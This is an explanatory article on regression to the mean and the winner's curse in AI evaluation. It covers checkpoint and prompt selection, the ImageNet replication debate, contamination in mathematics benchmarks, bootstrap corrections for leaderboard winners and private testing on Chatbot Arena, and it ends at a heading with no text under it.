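# The regression fallacy applied to AI: benchmark jumps, leaderboard selection and progress forecasts

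## Why does the best of many noisy scores tend to fall on a retest?

Regression to the mean is the tendency of a result picked for being extreme to be closer to average when measured again, and it occurs wherever a measurement contains some chance. The top scorer in an exam is usually both able and lucky, and only the ability carries over to the next exam. The regression fallacy is the mistake of attributing this return towards the average to a cause, or of expecting the extreme result to continue. Both matter in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the published scores are often the best of several attempts.

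Francis Galton, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. The children deviated from the average height only two-thirds as far as their parents did. Using the same table, Galton also found that the parents of an unusually tall man deviated only one-third as far as he did. An imperfect correlation between the two heights is enough to produce this pattern in both directions, without any force pushing heights towards the average, since a son's height cannot affect his parents'. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, described flight instructors who praised each well-flown manoeuvre, saw the next attempt go worse, and concluded that praise does harm. But a pilot's skill changes slowly while execution varies from one attempt to the next, so pilots usually do worse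 after an exceptionally good attempt, whatever the instructor does. When Kahneman and Tversky put this case to graduate students with statistical training, none of them mentioned regression.

### From a measured score to a true score

A model's true score is its average over the whole pool of tasks that the benchmark samples from. The measured score is the true score plus sampling noise, the chance error from testing on a limited number of tasks. The typical size of that noise is the standard error, which is √(p(1−p)/N) for a pass rate p on N independent tasks.

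Suppose now that a model comes from a population of models whose true scores average μ, and that its measured score is x. The best estimate of its true score is

The best of many noisy scores tends to fall on a retest because it was probably helped by luck, which a retest doesn't reliably repeat. If true scores and noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, the expected true score of a model with observed score x is E[true | observed] = μ + r(x − μ), where μ is the mean true score and r = (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of noise). Noise makes r less than 1, so when the top score is above μ, the model's expected score on a retest with fresh noise is lower than its first score.

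Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It moves a measurement towards a prior expectation, and moves noisier measurements further. The formula is exact if true scores and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Under other distributions it is only the best straight-line estimate, and it can be badly wrong if a few members of the population are far from the rest.

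The share of a model's lead over the mean that should survive a retest depends on r. Let the population mean be 60 points and the noise have a standard deviation of 2. If true scores have a standard deviation of 5, then r = 25/29, or about 0.86, and a measured 70 implies a true score of about 68.6, so most of the 10-point lead is real. If true scores have a standard deviation of only 1, then r = 1/5, and a measured 64 implies a true score of about 60.8, so the 4-point lead is mostly luck.

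People rarely make this correction unprompted. Kahneman and Tversky told 108 graduate students that someone had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that the score was the sum of a true score and a random error. They then asked for a range that would contain the true score. Seventy-three students gave a range centred on 140, as if the error were as likely to be negative as positive. When a score is that far above the population average, the error is more likely to be positive.

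### The best of ten checkpoints

Suppose a team tests ten checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, on 500 questions and publishes the highest score. All ten have a true score of 70%. The standard error of each measured score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.05 percentage points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score is on average about 70 + 1.54 × 2.05, or 73.2%.

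Those 3.2 points are the winner's curse, the average amount by which the top candidate's measured score exceeds its true score because the team picked it for that score. The same checkpoint would average 70% on 500 new questions. A rerun on the old questions might not reveal the problem, since it would include the same questions that happened to suit the winner.

Ten checkpoints of one run would not have independent errors, though, because they tend to get the same questions right and wrong. If their errors correlate at 0.75, three-quarters of the noise variance is common to all ten. This common part raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the remaining quarter of the variance inflates the winner's score, and its standard deviation is half the original (√0.25 = 0.5). The winning score would then be about 71.6%.

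The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. The expected maximum is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for four draws, 1.77 for sixteen and about 3.2 for a thousand. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, considered 1,000 independent classifiers, all truly 90% accurate, tested on 3,000 items. The best of them has an expected score of 91.7%. When they let the classifiers' errors correlate and spread their true accuracies between 87.5% and 90%, the figure fell to 91.0%. The inflation also hides real progress. In the simpler version, a newcomer with a true accuracy of about 91.05%, significantly better than 90% by the usual test, would match the old record's expected score only about one time in ten.

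Choosing the top scorer still makes sense when every candidate comes from the same population and faces the same amount of noise. Shrinkage then moves all the scores by the same proportion without changing their order, so the candidate with the highest measured score also has the highest expected true score. If the ten checkpoints' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 2.05 points, equal to that of the noise, and the errors are independent, the winner will on average have a measured score of about 74.5% and a true score of about 72.2%. The team gains a little over two points by choosing it over an average checkpoint, but its measured score is too high by about the same amount.

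Shrinking scores toward the mean can change their ranking when the noise differs between candidates. Suppose the models' true scores have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 points. If one model scores 74% on 100 questions, its estimate shrinks to about 70.7%. If another scores 73% on 2,000 questions, its estimate shrinks only to about 72.4%, so it is the better choice. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) argues more generally that business decision-makers who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, and that they should adjust the estimates with a prior before ranking them.

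### How much scores vary in practice

The standard error accounts only for chance in which tasks are on the test. A score can also change when the same model is rerun on the same tasks, or when a model is retrained with the same recipe.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI coding agents ten times per configuration on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real software bugs. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero did not remove the variation. One agent at that setting averaged 22.3%, with runs ranging from 19.8% to 25.2%. A gain of two or three points from a single run of each system is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

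Scores on smaller tests vary more by chance. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) repeated one configuration 23 times on the same 95 tool-use tasks and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4%. Part of that spread came from the grader, a language model that wrote a new marking scheme for each run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues changed only the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on competition mathematics tests of 30 and 40 problems. They also retested several small models whose developers had reported gains from further training. The gains were all within the range of scores that the starting model got by chance without that training.

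Training also adds variation to scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training runs that differed only in their seed, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the data. Their scores varied about twice as much as the sampling error of the 1,000-item test would suggest. A lucky seed may produce a model that really is better and will keep its advantage when retested on new questions, but another team that trains from the same recipe should expect an average seed. For developers who cannot afford to train a large model many times, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation in score among the last few checkpoints of a single run as a proxy.

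### Choosing prompts on the questions that supply the score

Teams also select among prompts, the instructions that accompany each question, and software can now write and test hundreds of them. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) measured the effect of using the same questions to pick the winning prompt and to produce its published score. They ran two automatic search methods on eleven open models, using the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The winning prompt's score exceeded the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on subject and search method.

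Not all of that gap is luck. The reference was an average over all the shortlisted prompts, with only slightly more weight on the better ones, so the gap includes any real advantage the best prompt had. A second comparison in the same experiment comes closer to measuring the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues chose the prompt on one part of the questions and scored it on the rest, over repeated random splits. The result was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's own score in all four combinations of subject and method. This probably still overstates the effect slightly, because choosing a prompt on fewer questions also makes the choice worse. Even a small gap can reverse a conclusion. For one model, GLM-4, the default prompt scored 25.5% in mathematics. The winning prompt's own score was 25.7%, but the split procedure gave 24.5% at the smallest search budget, so the search had probably achieved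 nothing.

The effect is far larger when the selection set is tiny. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. With 16 selection questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, starting from a program that was already good. With 16 questions, its internal scores rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

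The basic remedy is to select on one set of questions and report the score on another. The winner's luck on the first set doesn't affect the second, so the second score is right on average, though still noisy. Hu and Tang found that 64 untouched questions removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain but left single estimates off by about 6 points, and that resolving a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions. The protection is also lost if a team dislikes the reported score and goes back to pick another candidate, because it is then using the second set for selection too.

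### A repair that does nothing

The worst of many noisy scores tend to rise on a retest for the same reason, and the causal form of the fallacy usually arises here, when people credit the rise to something done between the tests. Suppose a benchmark has 100 categories of 20 questions each, and a model's true score is 80% in every category. The standard error per category is about 9 points, so the ten lowest categories will average about 64%. The developers take these for weaknesses, add training data aimed at them, and test again with new questions. Even if the added data have no effect, the ten categories will average about 80% on the retest, an apparent gain of 16 points.

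Meanwhile, the ten highest categories would fall from about 94% to 80%, and someone may well conclude that the repair harmed performance on them. This would be the same error the flight instructors made, but about the effect of training data rather than praise and blame.

The developers could detect this mistake with an untreated comparison group. They could take the twenty lowest categories, which would average about 67%, and choose ten of them at random for the repair. On the retest both halves would rise to about 80%, and the difference between them, which is the actual effect of the repair, would be close to zero. In practice, categories differ in difficulty, so the lowest ones rise only part of the way back to the overall average. The comparison still works because both halves rise by about the same amount, apart from any effect of the repair.

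### Other reasons for a lower second score

A drop on a fresh test set, meaning items that played no part in building or choosing the model, does not prove that selection inflated the old score, because the old test questions may have leaked into the training data. A model that has partly memorized the answers does worse on new questions even if nobody picked it for its score, and it keeps its advantage on the old questions however many times they are rerun.

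Adaptive overfitting is score inflation from repeatedly adjusting models in response to results on the same test set. It overlaps with selection, since each adjustment a developer keeps is a small selection. But the errors can build up over many rounds, and the calculation for a single choice among ten no longer applies. Hu and Tang's experiments involve both. With 16 questions, the measured gain from rewrites accepted in the first round was too high by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly what a formula for one-off selection predicted. After 11 to 20 rounds on the same questions, the inflation was 13.6 points.

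Scores may also fall because the new test is harder, in which case they fall whether or not anyone selected the models. To check, researchers can run both tests on models chosen without regard to their old scores. Selection gives these models no reason to drop on average, so any average drop must have another source. The distinction between selection and difficulty was central to the debate over new test images for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. It applies equally to public leaderboards, where *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that first place reflects luck as well as ability.

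Comparing different kinds of model can also help explain a drop in scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did well on the 2024 edition of a mathematics competition but markedly worse on the 2025 edition. Models trained on worked examples held up better. A harder exam should have lowered both groups' scores, so they suspected overfitting to the older test.

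## Did the drop on new ImageNet images come from selecting the best models?

The drop seems to have come mainly from the new images being harder, though readers often take it as proof that years of picking the best models on one test set had inflated the scores. Regression to the mean did play a large part, but it acted on the images that researchers selected for the new test, not on the models.

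Researchers had been comparing models on the same 50,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They also built one for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images. For both, they returned to the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet, from photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals, and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

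Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. In top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses, the best model's drop equalled about five years of progress.

### Why Recht and colleagues rejected adaptive overfitting

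Let S be the old test images and D the larger population they came from, and let S′ and D′ be the same for the new images. If A is a model's accuracy, the drop splits into three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The adaptivity gap, A(S) − A(D), is the amount by which the old score exceeds the model's true score. The winner's curse and adaptive overfitting would both increase it. The distribution gap, A(D) − A(D′), is the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The generalization gap, A(D′) − A(S′), is the sampling noise of the new test. This noise is far too small to explain the drop, because 10,000 images give a 95% confidence interval of at most about ±1 point.

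For a single model, the experiment measures only the sum of the adaptivity and distribution gaps, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Developers of later models had more past results on the old images to learn from, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated the later scores most, and the later gains should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, the gains were larger on the new images, and the models' order barely changed. In a linear fit, each extra point on the old images came with about 1.69 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. AlexNet, an early deep network, lost 12.5 points on the new ImageNet images, while the best model lost 10.7. A still older method lost 11.0 points, which the winner's curse can't explain because its score of 35.1% put it near the bottom of the ranking.

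Recht and colleagues acknowledged that reusing a test set could make every model lose roughly the same number of points on new images, which the slopes don't rule out. Later models would then still look better on new images, and nobody would notice the loss. Ruling this out would probably require new images from exactly the same population as the old ones.

The size of the old test set also counts against simple selection as an explanation. At 83% accuracy on 50,000 images, the standard error is about 0.17 points. Even the best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would score only about half a point too high, by the same expected-maximum calculation used for the ten checkpoints. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that researchers could test 257,397 models of typical accuracy on those images and still have a 95% chance that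 every score was within a point of the model's true accuracy.

That guarantee only covers models fixed in advance. If k is the number of models and n the number of images, the worst error grows like √(log k / n) for fixed models, but it can reach the order of √(k/n) if an analyst uses each score to design the next model. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, these are about 1 point and 14 points, ignoring constants. So adaptive overfitting could in theory have produced the whole drop. The evidence against this explanation comes from how the scores of real models changed.

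### Regression to the mean in the choice of images

Recht and colleagues paid crowd workers to check whether each candidate photograph matched its label. They called the share of workers who accepted an image its selection frequency, and found that it strongly affected the models' scores. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test. The version meant to match the old images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the old images, and the models' accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower on it. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the old images in a version with an average selection frequency of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher in one with 0.93. The 3.2-point drop is odd because workers had accepted those images more readily than the old ones.

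*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced the problem to how Recht and colleagues matched the new images to the old ones. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten workers whether each image fit its label, including a sample of the old images. They then chose new images so that the share of workers who said yes, called the selection frequency, had the same distribution as in the old test. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from candidates in that range.

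With only ten workers per image, each frequency is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the rate at which workers in general would accept the image. ImageNet's creators had already filtered the old images for quality, while the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with lower true rates. A new candidate that 8 of 10 workers accepted was therefore more likely to owe some of those votes to luck than an old image with the same 8 votes. As a result, matching on the measured frequency produced new images with lower true rates than the old ones.

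Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads and the other fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same recorded flips as the rigged ones, so the records can't be used to tell them apart. In ten more flips, each fair coin would land heads about five times.

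They also worked out a toy version of the image problem. Suppose that the true acceptance rates of the candidates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that those of the old images follow Beta(α + 1, β). If n workers judge each image, the true rates in the matched set follow the mixture

[n/(n + α + β)] · Beta(α + 1, β) + [(α + β)/(n + α + β)] · Beta(α, β)

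With n = 10 and α = β = 2, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the new test is like one that takes 71% of its images from the old distribution and 29% from the unfiltered pool. Its average true rate is 57.1%, between the pool average of 50% and the target of 60%. With 40 workers, the old distribution's share would be 91%, and the match would be exact only with an unlimited number of workers. The weight n/(n + α + β) is the factor r of the shrinkage formula, applied to images instead of models.

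To see how far this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues showed the new images and a sample of the old ones to 40 workers each. The workers accepted the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Both rates are well above the earlier measurements, probably because they screened their workers. But the new images, which had previously had a slightly higher acceptance rate than the old ones, now had a clearly lower one. Changes to the set-up can't be the whole explanation, because the bias was also visible in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with the votes of five of the original workers, those votes overstated the selected images' acceptance rate by 2 to 3 points relative to the remaining workers' votes. Accuracy fell by 14 points on a test matched with five workers and by 12 points on one matched with ten.

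They then estimated how models would have scored if the new images had matched the old ones in true acceptance rate. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Even 40 votes contain some noise, and after modelling that noise, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points remained unexplained. A correction with different assumptions left 4.6 points. The remainder may include adaptive overfitting and other differences between the two sets of photographs or between the workers who judged them.

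This correction both weakens and supports Recht and colleagues' argument. The slope for ImageNet fell to 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer clearly lost less accuracy than earlier ones, which had been the most striking evidence against adaptive overfitting. A slope of 1 still means that gains on the old images carried over in full to the new ones. The slopes could not rule out a constant loss from reusing the test set, but such a loss could now explain only the remaining drop of about 3.6 points.

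### Competitions with a hidden half

Competitions on the website Kaggle avoid the matching problem because the organizers usually split one test set at random. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set but see only their score on the public part, and the private part decides the winner. Both parts come from the same population, so a difference in difficulty would not explain systematically higher public scores.

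Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the two scores nearly always agreed closely. Among the top 10% of submissions by public score, where both the winner's curse and adaptive overfitting should be strongest, the scores still agreed in two of the four largest competitions. In the other two they differed by about a point, but the public score was higher in only one of them. Statistical tests found more gaps than chance alone should produce, particularly near the top, so some overfitting probably occurred, though its effect was typically under one point.

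The exceptions had unusual test sets. The public part of one test set contained 90 examples, and one test set of about 4,000 recordings came from only seven people. In the worst case, the organizers confirmed that the split had not been properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but they call for broader evidence before anyone treats this as a rule.

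One proposed reason for so little overfitting after so much reuse of the test set is that the models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues found that two ImageNet models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. When models make similar errors, their scores differ less by luck, so selecting the best one inflates its score less. The same applies to checkpoints from a single training run. But this pairwise similarity by itself raised the number of models that researchers could safely test only about fourfold.

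Another possible reason is that researchers respond to only part of the feedback they get. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, an entrant's published score can improve at most about a hundred times, however many submissions there are, so entrants learn little from small chance fluctuations. The largest error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root. Researchers may follow a similar rule without intending to, if they build on models that beat the record and ignore the rest. Recht and colleagues thought their data gave little reason to prefer either explanation.

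### Old and fresh questions for language models

All of this evidence concerns image classifiers and competition entries from before 2020. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) accepts the reassuring reading of the image results but judges contamination (test questions leaking into the training data) a much larger risk for language models, because developers train them on text from the web.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most informative recent comparison, in *VeRA*. They used a language model to turn each problem in a mathematics benchmark into a small program that generates new versions of the problem and calculates their answers. The new versions have different numbers and wording but the same underlying computation. They then tested 16 models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the original problems and the new versions. The benchmarks included AIME, an American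 high-school competition; GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems; and Beyond-AIME, a harder and less widely used set.

| Benchmark | Hard for these models? | Widely circulated? | Old problems | New versions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No | Yes | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | Yes | Much less | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | Yes | Yes, for a shorter time | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
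| AIME 2024 | Yes | Yes | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

Beyond-AIME is the control that the ImageNet experiment lacked. If rewriting had made problems harder in general, scores there should have dropped too. Rewriting also changed the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems by similar amounts, but scores fell twice as much on the 2024 set. This pattern held when two other language models wrote the new versions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the specific AIME problems. The drop varied enough between models to change their rankings. On AIME 2024, GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

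The comparison separates familiarity with the problems from the effects of rewriting them, but it doesn't show how a model became tuned to particular problems. The AIME questions may have been in the training data, as Cheng and colleagues suspect, though they note that confirming this would require access to those data. Developers may also have adjusted their training methods or picked checkpoints by AIME score. With only 30 problems a year, the standard error at 84% can be as large as 6.7 points, forty times the figure for ImageNet, so even ordinary selection could inflate a score noticeably. The estimated drop is also less certain than its published interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points implies, because the interval accounts for variation among the 16 models but not for the choice of so few problems.

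The same experiment contains a case of test questions regressing to the mean. Cheng and colleagues also generated versions that were meant to be harder. On AMO-Bench, whose creators had kept only olympiad problems that challenged strong models, average accuracy rose from 31.8% on the originals to 44.6% on these versions. One likely reason is that the originals had been picked for being unusually hard, and new problems modelled on them were less so. The method also favours problems whose answers a program can compute and another model can check, which tends to exclude the hardest ones.

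A gap between old and new questions is harder to interpret without a control like Beyond-AIME. For example, GSM1k is a set of 1,000 problems that people wrote to mirror GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a lower score on GSM1k could come from memorization, imperfect matching or reliance on GSM8K's style. The leading model families show little or no gap between the two sets.

Other benchmarks keep some of their questions private. On *GIM* (2026), 47 model configurations placed in nearly the same order on public and private questions (a correlation of about 0.97), with no sign of inflated public scores. On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use with 500 public and 500 private tasks, most models did better on the public half, by up to 9.6 points. If the split was random, chance could easily make one half about 3 points easier, but that difference should help all models about equally.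 The gaps varied by developer, averaging 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. *MCP-Atlas* treats this as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination.

A private test set may be too small to show whether a model's score depends on what its developer has seen. Epoch AI, which runs the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, withholds part of it from OpenAI. In the three easier tiers, OpenAI has all 290 problems but only 237 of the solutions. In the hardest tier, it has 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the easier problems for which OpenAI has solutions and 42% of the rest. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the 20 withheld. Neither difference was statistically significant.

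## How much do leaderboards overstate the model in first place?

Luck in the choice of tasks typically inflates the top score by about one point on public benchmarks of a few hundred tasks, and by three or four points on tests of 50 tasks. This inflation can easily exceed the leader's margin over the second-place model. Developers can inflate the score further by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best, though researchers disagree about how much this helps.

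The estimates for task luck come from *SOTA or Luck?*, by Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues. They used a bootstrap, a statistical method that draws new samples from data already collected. Nobody knows the leader's true score, so nobody can simply subtract it from the published one. But a researcher can hold the contest again on a random sample of the benchmark's own tasks, with each model's full-benchmark score standing in for its true score. For a benchmark with N tasks, the steps are:

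1. Draw m tasks at random, allowing repeats, where m is smaller than N. They set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.
2. Rank all the models again on those m tasks.
3. Take the new winner, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the m tasks.
4. Average this difference over 5,000 draws and multiply by √(m/N), because a smaller sample is noisier and inflates the winner more.

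The result is an estimate of the winner's curse, and subtracting it from the top score gives the corrected score. The same procedure corrects the scores in second place, third place and so on.

The samples are smaller than the benchmark because two equally able models rarely get exactly the same score. With full-sized samples, the method would treat the accidental gap between them as real and underestimate the inflation. In a smaller sample, the noise is larger than such gaps, so closely matched models have nearly equal chances of coming first. Each draw also keeps all the models' results on a task together, which preserves their tendency to fail on the same tasks.

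### The leaders on SWE-bench Verified

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified as of 27 February 2026. It had 500 tasks and 173 entries, each a model combined with the software that lets it work as a coding agent. Two entries, both using Claude 4.5 Opus, shared first place with 79.2%. The estimated inflation was 0.9 points, which gives a corrected score of 78.3%. Thirteen equally good entries with independent errors would have inflated the top score by about 3 points. The actual correction is smaller partly because agents tend to fail on the same tasks and partly because some lower-ranked entries really are worse.

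The order at the top is much less certain than it looks from the scores. In the repeated draws, the two leaders had a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of coming first, and the third-placed entry, which scored 78.8%, had a 26.4% chance. For each entry, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues calculated a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of the draws, and for both leaders it runs from first to sixth. They then grouped entries into tiers so that the ranges within a tier have at least one rank in common. The top tier has 13 entries, or 24 if the ranges cover 95% of the draws. Entries in the same tier need not be equally good, but 500 tasks are too few to settle their order.

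The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points, so those seven are each weak evidence that the new leader was better than the old one. This comparison is rough, because the 0.9-point estimate is for the leaders of February 2026, and each earlier record was probably inflated too. It casts little doubt on progress over the year as a whole, because the 13 increases must add up to more than six points, far more than inflation of about one point could explain.

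### Smaller tests, larger corrections

The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks and was more than a point on seven of them. At least two models shared the top tier on 12 of the 14. The table shows a selection of these results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction (points) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 3.86 | 19 |
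| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 84.21% | 2.20 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench (answers to real users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 0.09 | 2 |

The number of tasks matters most when several models have similar scores. Tau2 Telecom has as few tasks as Tau2 Retail, but its leader was alone in the top tier and close to a perfect score, so luck could add little to its score.

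Among closely matched models, the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,000 tasks to cut its inflation from 0.9 points to 0.45, assuming the same models and the same kind of tasks.

### How well does the correction work?

To check the method, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and scored the winner on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the mean error of the winning score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so 2.38 points on the half-benchmarks correspond to about 1.7 on the full tests.

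In simulated benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, where every model's true score was known, the correction cut the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single winning score (the root-mean-square error) fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because subtracting the average luck of winners doesn't reveal whether a particular winner was luckier than most.

The method can also overcorrect. In one simulation, two models had true scores of 50% and 60% on a 500-task test. The better one nearly always won, and the true inflation was under 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points on average. With true scores of 50% and 50.5%, the inflation was about 1.2 points and the worse model won 43% of the time. The correction removed most of that inflation but could not fix the ranking when the worse model won.

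More importantly, the correction covers only luck in which tasks are on the test. The 0.9 points don't include the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, so a team that publishes its best run inflates its score in a second way. The correction also doesn't account for leaked questions, models repeatedly adjusted to the same test, or results that developers chose not to publish.

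### How often is the leader truly the best?

Someone choosing a model may care less about the exact score than about whether the leader is the best model. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) reports simulations based on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks downloadable models. In these simulations, the top-scoring model was truly the best 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A set of candidates had to contain between 8 and 35 models to include the true best with 95% confidence. The top scorer is still a sensible choice, because the winner among 20 nearly equal models will usually be almost as good as the best of them.

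Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, used an earlier version of the same ranking to compare models with the next-ranked model from another developer. Only three of the 394 leads passed an ordinary test of statistical significance, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to be close, so this result doesn't cast doubt on comparisons between models far apart in the ranking.

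A significant lead in average score can depend on one or two datasets. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) examines ten public leaderboards and finds that more than half of the comparisons between top models fail at least one of three requirements: a lead of meaningful size, consistency across tasks, and a result that holds when a dataset is removed.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

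All these calculations take the published entries as given, but on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), developers could also decide which entries to publish. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, under which an AI model rated d points above its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Developers can test unreleased models under anonymous labels, and the site publishes ratings only for models that become public.

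*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified the private entries that were live between January and March 2025. Meta had 27, all in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. According to the paper's conference abstract, the model that came out of the 27 tests entered the public ranking in second place.

Meta's launch announcement, which Simon Willison quotes in *llama 4*, reported a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The Arena team then explained, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta had customized this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. The version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

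Visitors had voted on two different models, so the difference between second and 32nd place is not regression to the mean. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the published Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Each score in such a collection could be accurate even though no single model would have achieved them all.

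Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site, also tested how much developers could gain from private entries. They submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had an interval of about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. The test still shows that a developer could gain a few places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better rating.

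They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

### Is the gain luck or a better model?

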